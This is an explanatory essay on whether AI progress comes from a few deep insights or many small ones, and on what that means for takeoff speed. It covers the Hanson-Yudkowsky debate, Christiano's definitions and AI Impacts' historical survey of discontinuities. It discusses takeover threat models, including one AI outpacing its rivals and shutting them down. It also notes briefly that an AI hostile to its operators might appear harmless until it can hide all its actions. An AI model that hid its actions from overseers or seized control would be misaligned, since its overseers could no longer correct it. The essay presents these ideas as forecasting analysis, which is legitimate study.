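# Lumpy or granular: does AI progress come from a few deep insights or many small improvements, and what follows for AI takeoff?

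## The question and the terms it needs

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes partly from new ideas about how to build AI systems. Most of these ideas make a system a little faster, cheaper or more accurate, but a few have changed what the whole field works on. Since 2008 forecasters have argued over whether big ideas or small ones will bring AI to abilities far beyond any human's, because the answer bears on who ends up in control. A developer that finds one advance worth more than everything its rivals have can pull far ahead. If progress instead takes thousands of small advances, no developer is likely to have many that the others lack, and the leading developers should stay close to one another.

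### Takeoff, compute, lumpy, granular

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody has seen one yet, so arguments about it rely heavily on how AI has improved so far.

Most current AI systems are models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training means adjusting those numbers, over many examples, until the model's outputs improve. Training and running a model both use compute, or computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A developer who wants a better model can buy more compute, gather more or better data, or find a method that gets more out of the compute and data they already have. The dispute about big and small ideas is mainly about methods, though compute and data often come up too.

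Innovation is lumpy when most of the total gain comes from a few large advances, and granular when most of it comes from many small ones. The economist Robin Hanson brought the word "lumpy" into discussions of AI. Bergal (2019), who interviewed Hanson for the research group AI Impacts, describes the idea as a few big improvements rather than "a slow and steady trickle of progress". Hanson uses the word for gains that are uneven in size, whereas accountants use it for income that arrives at uneven times, such as a large grant.

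### A worked example

Suppose that AI progress consists of a hundred improvements, each of which makes systems 5% better, and that their effects multiply. Together they make systems 1.05^100, or about 131, times better. If everyone shares ninety of them and one team alone has the other ten, that team leads by a factor of 1.05^10, or about 1.6. That lead is commercially useful but hardly enough to dominate the world. To lead tenfold, the team would have to keep about 47 of the hundred improvements to itself.

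If the total is still 131-fold but one advance is worth a factor of ten, about 53 improvements of 5% make up the rest. A team that alone holds the tenfold advance has a tenfold lead, which it gained by finding one thing and keeping it secret. The field as a whole has progressed as far as before, but how that progress is divided among advances determines how large a lead one discovery can give.

The example assumes that only the team has its advances. If rivals copy the tenfold idea within months, the tenfold lead lasts only months. The example also assumes that each improvement helps by itself. The entry *Lumpiness* on Issa Rice's wiki raises the possibility that small insights have little effect until the last one pushes the system past a threshold, in which case granular innovation could produce a sudden jump.

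### A matter of degree, and of boundaries

Lumpy and granular describe a distribution of gains, so a field can be more or less lumpy. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson describes a "maximally lumpy" case in which human-level AI arrives all at once. If such an event took two centuries on average and nobody could see it coming, there would be a 1 in 200 chance of it happening in any given year, including the next. Hanson thought that chance high enough to justify some preparation. As progress becomes less lumpy, the arrival date varies less around its average, and might be perhaps 10% early or late. Hanson places real innovation well towards the granular end, with many small gains and an occasional big one.

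*Lumpiness* asks how uneven a distribution must be to count as lumpy, but leaves the question open. Any spread of sizes might qualify, or only one with a thick tail, in which very large advances are much more common than a bell curve would predict. There is no agreed cut-off, so the claim that AI progress is lumpy tells us little without a number, such as the share of the total gain that comes from the ten largest advances.

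That share in turn depends on what one counts as the field. Because the gains in the worked example multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by logarithms, which gives the single tenfold advance 47% of the 131-fold total. If one counts a longer period or a broader field, in which the total gain was a millionfold, the same advance accounts for a sixth.

AlphaGo shows how much room this leaves for argument. The program, made by the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Christiano, whose part in the debate comes below, estimated that AlphaGo's successor was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend in computer Go, which is plainly a lump within Go. Hanson told AI Impacts that AlphaGo didn't fit a picture in which all teams advance equally at all times, but was consistent with seventy years of innovation in computing. AlphaGo had no visible effect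 on world economic output, which adds up more small things than almost any other measure. All of these descriptions are correct. Anyone who cites AlphaGo as evidence for lumpy or granular progress therefore has to say which field the claim is about, and whether one developer could take over anything important by winning in a field of that size.

### The debate of 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the long series of blog posts from late 2008 in which the question took its present form. The posts appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog the two men shared. Robin Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of AI smarter than humans. "Foom" was their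 word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts.

Hanson opened by imagining a company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in secret, until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a small chance. A few days later he listed some fifteen factors that decide how far the best competitor in a contest outruns the rest. One was "lumpy design". The more quality depends on a few crucial choices, the more it varies between competitors. The list also included differences in resources, the number of competitors, and information leaks, which narrow the gap because rivals copy the best. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added more, above all "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next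 round of production. Both sides therefore agreed from the start that lumpiness widens a winner's lead and that it is one influence among several.

According to Hanson's summary of 18 November, he and Yudkowsky also agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that coding it by hand would take a few big insights and many small ones. They disagreed most about how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and read Yudkowsky as putting it above 10%.

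Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore expected different futures. Hanson guessed that emulations, computer copies of scanned human brains, would arrive before hand-coded AI, in about two to six decades. Past trends led him to expect a transition lasting several years, after which the world economy would grow a hundred or a thousand times faster than now. He expected many AI developers to share in the growth because no one project could collect enough of the small improvements. Yudkowsky expected an AI to reach a point where it could keep improving itself, and then to become enormously more capable in what humans would consider a short time. He thought this could take a week, but his argument would still hold if it took two years. He expected this because he believed that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and architecture mostly a matter of deep insights.

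Almost a month into the exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky arrived at the same crux. On 7 December Hanson wrote that the disagreement seemed to come down to how powerful architecture is in AI and how quickly people can find insights about it. Hanson used "architecture" to mean the most important and least modular features of a system, and "content" to mean the many small parts that one developer can borrow from another. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, but Hanson thought even that was "nowhere near enough" for one project to take over the world. On 8 December Yudkowsky described a walk spent thinking about how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights" and how much is "unavoidable nitty-gritty".

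Neither man was describing the kind of AI that followed. Emulation has not arrived, and Yudkowsky, in a post from the same week, recalled telling an acquaintance that the work at hand was "emphatically not" using neural networks, the kind of model that now dominates the field. This should lower anyone's confidence in picking a winner from the old posts, though it doesn't settle who was right about the size of insights.

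Hanson and Yudkowsky met again in June 2011 for a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry had. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it.

### The exchange of 2021

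Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued the gradualist side in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in a chat channel, and the two then discussed their views. MIRI (2021) published the transcript on 22 November.

Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky rejects this and expects growth of around 5% a year to continue until AI abruptly kills everyone. Yudkowsky adds that a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. Christiano's view was closer to Yudkowsky's than the debate format suggests, since Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three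 chance, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Alexander also explains why people who worry about AI care so much about the answer. If takeoff is sudden, whoever has the first such AI controls what happens, and safety methods have to be ready before anyone can test them on slightly weaker systems. A slow takeoff gives warning and time for trial and error, but the outcome then depends on the usual messy interactions of governments and competing firms. On this view, people who expect a slower takeoff should work more on policy and less on getting every technical detail right in advance.

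By 2021 the participants had neural networks to argue about, among them AlphaGo and the language model GPT-3. Hanson had mostly asked whether one project could outrun the others, but Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of their time on a separate question, whether progress would be smooth. The older question came back a week later, in a conversation that the researcher Ajeya Cotra also joined. The three discussed whether advanced AI will be more like an innovation or more like a performance measure for a whole large industry, and Christiano agreed that this was the difference between the two views. An innovation can be the work of one small group with one good idea, while an industry's performance is the sum of what thousands of people do. Christiano argued that innovations usually start small and turn into industries before they matter much.

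### Large advances and large systems

There is another sense in which AI could be lumpy, and the two are easy to confuse. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler, best known for work on nanotechnology, published a book-length report on "Comprehensive AI Services". He proposed that very powerful AI could take the form of many separate services, often from separate firms, each with a narrow task, just as translation, speech recognition and internet search were then separate products. Learning to do a task would be a separate service from doing it.

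Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) welcomes Drexler's argument as similar to Hanson's own but distinguishes two kinds of lumpiness. Drexler was writing about task lumpiness, which is how much one system does, while Hanson had been writing about innovation lumpiness, which is how big the advances are. A task-lumpy service covers a wide range of tasks that people could split among smaller services only by losing much efficiency, and it is dangerous if it acts on the wrong values.

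Drexler's critics doubted that the tasks would stay separate. Rohin Shah expected the services to come first, but thought a single agent would beat them at most tasks once somebody could build one. He reasoned that deep learning tends to do better when developers train one system on a whole problem than when they design the parts by hand. Peter McCluskey, only mildly persuaded by Drexler, said modularity seems to matter less in machine learning than in ordinary software. Hanson compared the dispute to economists' debate over why some firms are large. A firm grows when making a thing itself is cheaper than buying it, and most scholars do not expect that to produce the giant monopolies that Marx and Engels predicted.

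None of this bears directly on the size of advances. One program could do every office job and still owe its quality to thousands of small refinements, most of which rival firms also know. Its owner would then have a very broad system but hardly any lead. A single great discovery about learning could also improve a hundred narrow services at once, and a firm that kept it secret could gain a large lead over its competitors without ever building a general agent.

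## Lumpiness, continuity, speed and concentration are separate properties

A large insight is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sudden jump in what AI can do, a takeoff too fast for anyone to respond to, or one developer getting far ahead. Forecasters care about large insights mostly because they expect all three to come with them.

Lumpiness is a property of a set of advances, while continuity is a property of a curve, such as the best chess program's rating plotted by year. A curve has a discontinuity where it jumps well above what its past trend predicted, so a curve that has always been steep has none. Speed is how much calendar time a takeoff lasts. Concentration is the extent to which the gains go to one developer rather than many. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* also distinguishes the steepness of a curve from the calendar time that passes.

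Lumpiness and discontinuity do tend to go together, and simple probability theory explains why. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* models AI progress as large insights that arrive rarely and at random in Yudkowsky's picture, and as small, regular steps in Christiano's. If a goal takes N advances that each arrive at random, the time needed to reach it typically differs from the average by about 1/√N of that average. The typical difference is 100% of the average for one advance and 10% for a hundred, the same figure Hanson suggested for less lumpy progress. This assumes that every advance takes effect as soon as someone finds it and that each one helps without the others. Both assumptions are often false for real technologies.

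### Fast small steps and slow large ones

Suppose again that every improvement makes AI systems 5% better. At one improvement a month, systems become 1.8 times better in a year. At one a day, they become about 54 million times better, although no single improvement adds more than 5%. The researcher Tom Davidson expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this sort of takeoff to Mount Everest, which rises continuously from each millimetre to the next but is still very steep.

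The printing press was a large advance whose benefits came slowly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a set of case studies in the history of technology, estimates that book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years soon after it, so the gain took generations to build up. Powered flight developed faster, but the first aeroplanes of 1903 travelled only hundreds of feet, and nobody flew the Atlantic non-stop until 1919. An AI insight that helps only after developers have built new chips or gathered new kinds of data would also take effect slowly, and rivals would have time to hear of it.

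### Thresholds and the first atomic bomb

Aeroplanes also show how steady improvement can end in a jump. The Wright brothers' first machine flew at up to 30 miles per hour, about the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Grace (2020) calculates in *Discontinuous progress in history* that if it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. It lacked the range, so for sixteen years faster aircraft did not raise crossing speeds. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

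Intercontinental missiles repeated the pattern in 1957. An unpowered projectile must travel at thousands of miles per hour to cross an ocean, so the first missile to do so was bound to be much faster than any aeroplane. Grace points out that anyone watching rocket speeds climb could have predicted this jump.

The atomic bomb is the most famous case, but it is more complicated. Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly half to roughly twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts that jump at around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

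A nuclear bomb needs a chain reaction, which has a threshold. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. If each fission causes 0.9 further fissions on average, one fission leads to a total of ten before the reaction dies out. At 0.99, the total is a hundred. At 1, the reaction sustains itself, and above 1 it grows. Physicists first reached this threshold with a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky grants that an almost critical pile existed before the critical one, but only "one hour earlier".

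The threshold explains why nobody had a bomb at half strength, but not why the bomb, once it worked, was thousands of times stronger than TNT. AI Impacts attributes that to nuclear reactions releasing far more energy than chemical ones. A threshold in a new chemical explosive would have produced a much smaller jump.

The bomb also shows that the last missing part need not be a great insight. The discovery of fission was a great insight, but physicists published it in early 1939, six years before the first bomb exploded. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, spent about 90% of its budget on factories and on producing fissile material, which was among the last things to arrive. We can learn from the date of the jump when the final requirement was met, but very little about which requirement was the hardest or the most original.

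If a machine needs twenty parts and does nothing with nineteen, whoever adds the twentieth sees the whole gain at once. But removing any other part would also stop the machine, so the fairest split gives each part 5% of the credit, and the innovation is granular even though progress jumps. A rival who already has nineteen parts needs only one more. A single tenfold insight, like the one in the earlier worked example, also produces a jump, but a rival who lacks it stays behind by a factor of ten however many ordinary parts they collect.

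Yudkowsky expects AI to have important thresholds, where a small gain in ability makes a large difference to the world. For example, an AI that wants to act against its operators' wishes has reason to wait and appear harmless if it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, but has reason to act once it can hide everything.

The standard reply is that people work hard to reach any threshold that is worth a lot. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can) gives the example of guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 metres per second. Gunmakers would pay up to nearly a hundred times the usual cost to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would hardly change.

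The bomb lends this some support. AI Impacts estimates that an early nuclear weapon cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to make, in 2014 dollars and excluding development, compared with about $10,400 for a ton of TNT. The comparison is rough, because the first figure covers a whole bomb and the second only the explosive. It also leaves out the military advantage of delivering 20,000 tons with one aircraft. And the reply depends on people seeing the threshold in advance. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists mostly thought nuclear weapons impossible until a few years before the first one, so nobody had been spending towards that threshold all along.

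### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. At growth of 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. To double in four years, it must grow by 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. The definition also allows growth to reach 100% a year right after that.

A reply to the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano, works through the simplest case, in which AI can replace people at everything and total output is the sum of AI and human output. If human output is 1 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI output rises from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 and total output was about 1.01. Total output almost doubled in those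 four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the small shortfall. By Christiano's definition this takeoff is slow, although AI output goes from about 1% of human output to 300% in five years.

If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is half of human output. By then, total output has grown by only about half over the previous four years, or by about two-thirds if human output grows at 3% a year, so the takeoff counts as fast. Two very similar futures can fall on opposite sides of the line, which may be why the reply raises the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50% while placing most of that chance close to the boundary. It gives much more abrupt scenarios less than a 10% chance. Christiano also expects AI and people to be complements, meaning they produce more together than the sum of what each could produce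 alone. That would bring economic effects forward and make the takeoff slower than the simple model implies.

A different objection in the post itself is that AI can improve gradually for years while its share of the economy stays too small to notice, and may be nearly superhuman by the time it shows up in world output. Yudkowsky adds that regulation and bureaucracy can also hide progress. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little to output if nearly all the delay comes from approval. Christiano's definition therefore tests AI's economic effects, so smooth improvement in AI ability may or may not satisfy it.

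*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that the word "slow" is misleading because people use it to mean "smooth", and a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time. Christiano had made the related point in his essay that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world more and sooner, because weaker systems transform the economy before the strongest ones exist. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. "Sooner" here means sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and the two sides disagree about when that will be.

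### Jumps in level and jumps in growth rate

A discontinuity, as defined above, is a jump in the level of the curve, which may then keep growing at its old rate. If the growth rate jumps instead, the curve has no gap but becomes steeper.

Suppose some ability has been improving by 10% a year. An advance that multiplies it by ten at once is worth ln 10 / ln 1.1, or about 24, years of progress at the old rate. If growth then returns to 10%, the ability is 14.6 times its starting level after four years. Now suppose a different advance adds nothing on the first day but raises growth to 100% a year. After one year the ability is only 1.8 times what it would have been on the old trend, but after four years it is 16 times its starting level, higher than after the tenfold jump.

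The land speed record had recently been rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year, and soon after the first jet-powered cars it was rising by 164. Yet AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress when it compared each record with the average rate up to then. Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, had both a large jump and a faster rate of progress. In 1987, a compound called YBCO raised the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts by 140 years' worth of progress, and the rate of improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year.

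Such combinations seem to be common. Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, Grace counted 15 with a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If this holds generally, a sudden jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and part of the pattern may come from how AI Impacts measured jumps. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers generally started a new, faster trend only at the third data point, so the first records set at a new growth rate could register as jumps.

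### AI Impacts' survey of past discontinuities

The survey was meant to find out how often technology jumps, so that people could judge how likely AI is to do so. The researchers collected around ninety suggestions of abrupt progress by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They then looked for historical data on related metrics, and dropped many suggestions because they could not find any. By 2020 they had examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators.

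AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. In their example, a metric has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. A jump counted as "robust" if a researcher also judged that the earlier trend was clear enough for the break from it to be meaningful.

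Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun, the intercontinental missile, nuclear weapons and YBCO. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump. On average, these jumps supplied 14% of the total progress in a trend, but a trend had only about a 0.1% chance of one in any given year. The two averages are so far apart because many trends cover long periods in which little happened. The 14% figure is the more useful starting point for estimating whether AI will pass a particular level in a jump.

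That starting point is probably too high, because the researchers went looking for abrupt progress. They say their figures give at best a rough upper limit for technology in general. They had earlier called the base rate extremely low. After the survey, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than previously thought, though still not that common. Only two of the trends were about AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. One was chess, where ratings rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. The other was image recognition, where AlexNet in 2012 was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Computer Go, the obvious place to look for a jump, was not among the 38.

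The choice of metric matters even more than the choice of cases. A metric can track what people mainly want from a product, or a desirable but secondary feature, such as the size of a ship. Sixteen of the trends tracked secondary features and averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The first telegraph cable was more than 2,000 years ahead of trend for sending a 140-character message, but it was so slow that a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The assumed shape of the trend can matter as much. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes grew exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on the accelerating curve that warships had been following.

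Yudkowsky argues that one can always find some step in a process that looks continuous, and that the world can change abruptly anyway. He is right that finding a smooth curve afterwards doesn't protect anyone from an abrupt change, but someone who looks hard enough can also find a metric that jumps. A forecast of a jump in AI is therefore worth little unless the forecaster names the metric beforehand, and it should be one that matters, such as the cost of getting a given job done.

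The survey is also weaker evidence about lumpy innovation than people tend to assume. Nuclear weapons and YBCO rested on new basic science. But the *Great Eastern* seems to have existed because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it would be good, and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun may have been feasible for some time before the German army wanted a weapon to frighten Parisians. Both reflected jumps in willingness to pay, while the transatlantic flight came from crossing a threshold. Because discontinuities can occur without great insights, we cannot use the survey to infer how unevenly the gains in AI are spread over its advances.

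### Concentration without a jump

A sudden jump does not necessarily concentrate power in one group. After the superconductor YBCO was discovered, other laboratories quickly found related materials, and by 1988 the record temperature for superconductivity had risen from just over 90 degrees above absolute zero to about 125. The jump to nuclear weapons did give the United States a monopoly, which lasted four years.

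Whether a decisive advantage requires a jump is more disputed. AI Impacts says it arguably does. A 2019 essay by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, listed in the index *AI Takeoff*, makes the opposite claim in its title, "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage". Simple arithmetic supports this claim. If all developers follow the same smooth curve and the leader is six months ahead, growth of 5% a year gives the leader an edge of 2.5%. If abilities grow tenfold a year, the same six months give a 3.2-fold edge, and a lead of two years gives a hundredfold one. The leader's advantage then depends on whether it can stay the same number of months ahead as progress speeds up. This is a central question about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems accelerate the improvement of AI software.

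| Size of advances | Course of progress | Speed | Concentration | Scenario and defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumpy | Discontinuous | A week to two years | One AI system | Deep insights let an AI improve itself far beyond everyone else (Yudkowsky) |
| Granular | Jump in growth rate | Several years | Many developers | The world economy moves to a much faster kind of growth (Hanson) |
| Mostly granular | Continuous | Output doubles in four years, then in one | A whole industry | Innovations start small and become industries before they matter much (Christiano) |
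| Left open | Continuous | About four years | Left open | AI goes from a fifth of jobs to all of them, then well past human ability (Davidson, in Astral Codex Ten) |
| Left open | Continuous | Gradual | One developer | A leader turns a modest head start into a decisive advantage (Kokotajlo, in *AI Takeoff*) |
| Granular | Discontinuous | Left open | Left open | Small insights do little until the last one completes the system (raised as a possibility in *Lumpiness*) |

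## The case that a few deep insights decide the outcome

Yudkowsky's scenario is the one that combines lumpy innovation, a sudden jump and a single winner. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defends it at length. One can lay out the argument there and in the 2008 posts as four premises:

1. General intelligence has a compact core, a small set of principles that works in every field.
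2. An AI with only part of the core does little that matters.
3. An AI with the whole core gets better at nearly everything at once, including AI research.
4. That AI gets far ahead before anyone else completes the core.

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture, which suggests to Yudkowsky that the extra breadth of human intelligence needed few new parts.

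The claim that a partial core does little comes from an argument about how an AI's improvements to itself help it find more. Suppose each improvement leads to k further improvements on average. As in a nuclear chain reaction, the threshold is k = 1. If k is below 1, the AI stalls until its programmers step in, as every AI had by 2013. If k is well above 1, the AI takes off. Yudkowsky calls this "bottleneck or breakthrough" and expects few systems to stay near the threshold for long. One modest change might therefore be all that separates an unimpressive AI from one that soon becomes too advanced for the other to catch up.

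The wait between rounds matters as much as k. In the first nuclear pile, k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. An AI that rewrites its own software has a much shorter wait than one that needs new chip factories. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. If the proceeds are reinvested every hour, the second investment grows about 6,300-fold in a year.

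Yudkowsky illustrates the last premise with an extreme case: a trick that yields superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. No rival will find the same trick in those five seconds. In a milder version, the nearest rival is seven days behind, and the leader improves enough in that time to shut the rival down.

Countries rarely pull away from each other like this, because knowledge crosses borders. Hominids could pull away from chimpanzees because chimpanzees had no way to copy hominid genes. A takeoff with one winner is therefore more likely if AI projects are as cut off from one another as species are. Yudkowsky lists what would cut them off: few leading projects, little publishing, and systems too different to use each other's improvements. He expected the returns on self-improvement to be large enough to produce one winner even without this isolation. But Hanson's arguments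 and the fast progress of open-source chess programs had persuaded him that a takeoff shared among many AIs was "not completely unthinkable".

### From ape to human

The main evidence for a compact core is that something like it seems to have appeared once before, in human evolution. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Surprised by Brains* imagines a Believer and a Skeptic arguing about whether brains could ever outpace natural selection. The Skeptic points out that optimisation has always taken millions of years and that hominids have so far produced only handaxes. A forecast extrapolated from that record would have been badly wrong, because brains did go on to outpace natural selection.

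Only a few hundred thousand generations separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Our brains have much the same gross anatomy as chimpanzee brains and are about four times as large, yet we have travelled to the Moon. Yudkowsky attributes this difference in ability to better algorithms rather than brain size. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so he thinks humans would probably have appeared much sooner if a bigger ape brain were enough. He also sees no sign that each improvement took evolution ten times as long as the one before.

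The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If better algorithms had only saved energy, brains would have shrunk and done the same thinking with less. Brains grew instead, so at least some of the improvements must have made extra brain tissue more valuable.

Hanson's explanation in the debate was that humans had made a one-time gain. Once a species can pass on what it learns, knowledge accumulates over generations, and that did more than any single brain to put people on the Moon. An AI that starts out in a world full of books cannot repeat that gain. Yudkowsky accepts that such thresholds exist but doubts that a species as young as ours has crossed them all, since humans still cannot copy a skill from one head to another or rewrite their own brains. The best counterargument, which he states himself, is that going from no shared knowledge to a little may be worth far more than going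 from a little to perfect sharing.

Christiano objects in "Takeoff Speeds" that natural selection did little to improve apes' talent for technology or culture for most of primate history, because it made little difference to how many offspring they left. Once that talent began to increase the number of offspring, it improved quickly. AI developers, however, want useful systems from the start. They will take any easy improvement in general ability as soon as they can find it, so a huge one is unlikely to be left over at the end.

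Yudkowsky had considered a version of this in 2013, supposing that selection on brains became a thousand times stronger over the last 1.8 million years. He answered with a result from population genetics. In a population of N, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading to everyone, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. If s is 3% and N is 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations. If s is a hundred times smaller, the chance is 0.06% and the time is about 87,500 generations, so only a few such mutations could have spread one after another between ape and human. The fitness gain from each mutation therefore cannot have dwindled to almost nothing, however strong the selection. Each mutation's improvement to thinking ability could still have dwindled if small differences in cleverness brought disproportionately large gains in fitness,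 for example through competition for mates.

This is a good argument that gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder to achieve between ape and human, and Yudkowsky needs that to be true if self-improvement is to keep producing gains. But it does not answer Christiano's point. If selection did intensify, then by Yudkowsky's own account a great deal of optimisation went into the human brain, and the change was less modest than it looks. If the change really did take little optimisation, we still have to ask whether AI developers would overlook something so valuable for long. They might if they don't know where to look, but we can't learn whether they do from the history of apes.

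### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a new version of its Go program. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for his side. The original AlphaGo had started by imitating expert games, and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both, with no hand-designed features and no human games to learn from. After three days of playing against itself, it was better than any human. It ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips and was the strongest AlphaGo yet.

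Yudkowsky recalled that in their 2008 debate, Hanson expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than architecture, and expected any leader to depend on components from many other firms. One laboratory built AlphaGo Zero, which discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from posing no threat to professionals to playing far better than any of them, without the self-improvement on which Yudkowsky had based most of his case. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

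Hanson replied that one big gain shouldn't much change our estimate of how big such gains usually are. Similarly, we learn little about the overall distribution of earthquakes from one huge earthquake, or about the distribution of terrorist attacks from the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two big AI advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

How much one event should count depends on how rare each side expected it to be. Suppose advances as large as AlphaGo Zero arrive at random, on average once every twenty years if progress is granular and once every five years if it is lumpy. The chance of at least one in five years is then 22% if progress is granular and 63% if it is lumpy, so seeing one in that time should roughly triple the odds in favour of the lumpy view. The chances of at least two are 2.6% and 26%, so seeing two should multiply the odds by ten. Someone who started at ten to one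 against lumpy progress would still doubt it after one such advance and would be undecided after two. Hanson is right that two would count for much more than one, but with these numbers one still counts for a fair amount.

The reply also doesn't address Yudkowsky's other point, that a program did better without human knowledge. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* does, by looking at AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero trained on 5,000 of Google's chips and played far more games than any human expert could in a lifetime, so it didn't learn more from each game than people do. It could play so many because a tiny program can simulate Go perfectly, but nobody has a perfect simulator for running a company or treating a disease.

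Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He wrote that humans had the same simple game and still needed centuries to learn to play it well. If critics now think the rest of the world is too hard for an AI to learn quickly, he wants them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it, which is a fair request. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a simple method can beat accumulated knowledge where practice is very easy to get, but it is weak evidence about gains across all domains at once.

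On a podcast, Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson proposed checking whether citations are more unevenly spread in machine learning than in other fields, a test that draws on his wider evidence about innovation.

### A brain in a basement

The ape argument may not apply to today's AI. Yudkowsky wrote that if engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. If they did, he would conclude that they had matched *Homo erectus* without building anything like its brain, just as chess programs beat people without playing as people do. Large language models, which learn mainly by predicting human writing, may also have gained their abilities without working like a brain. If so, the short distance from ape to human is little guide to how far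 these models have to go.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks that language models lack the core of intelligence and that a different, brain-like kind of AI will have it. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects this kind of AI in perhaps 5 to 25 years. Training it from scratch to human level would take less than a thousandth of the compute used to train leading language models in 2022, or about 2×10^22 FLOPs. One gaming graphics card might be enough, though Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

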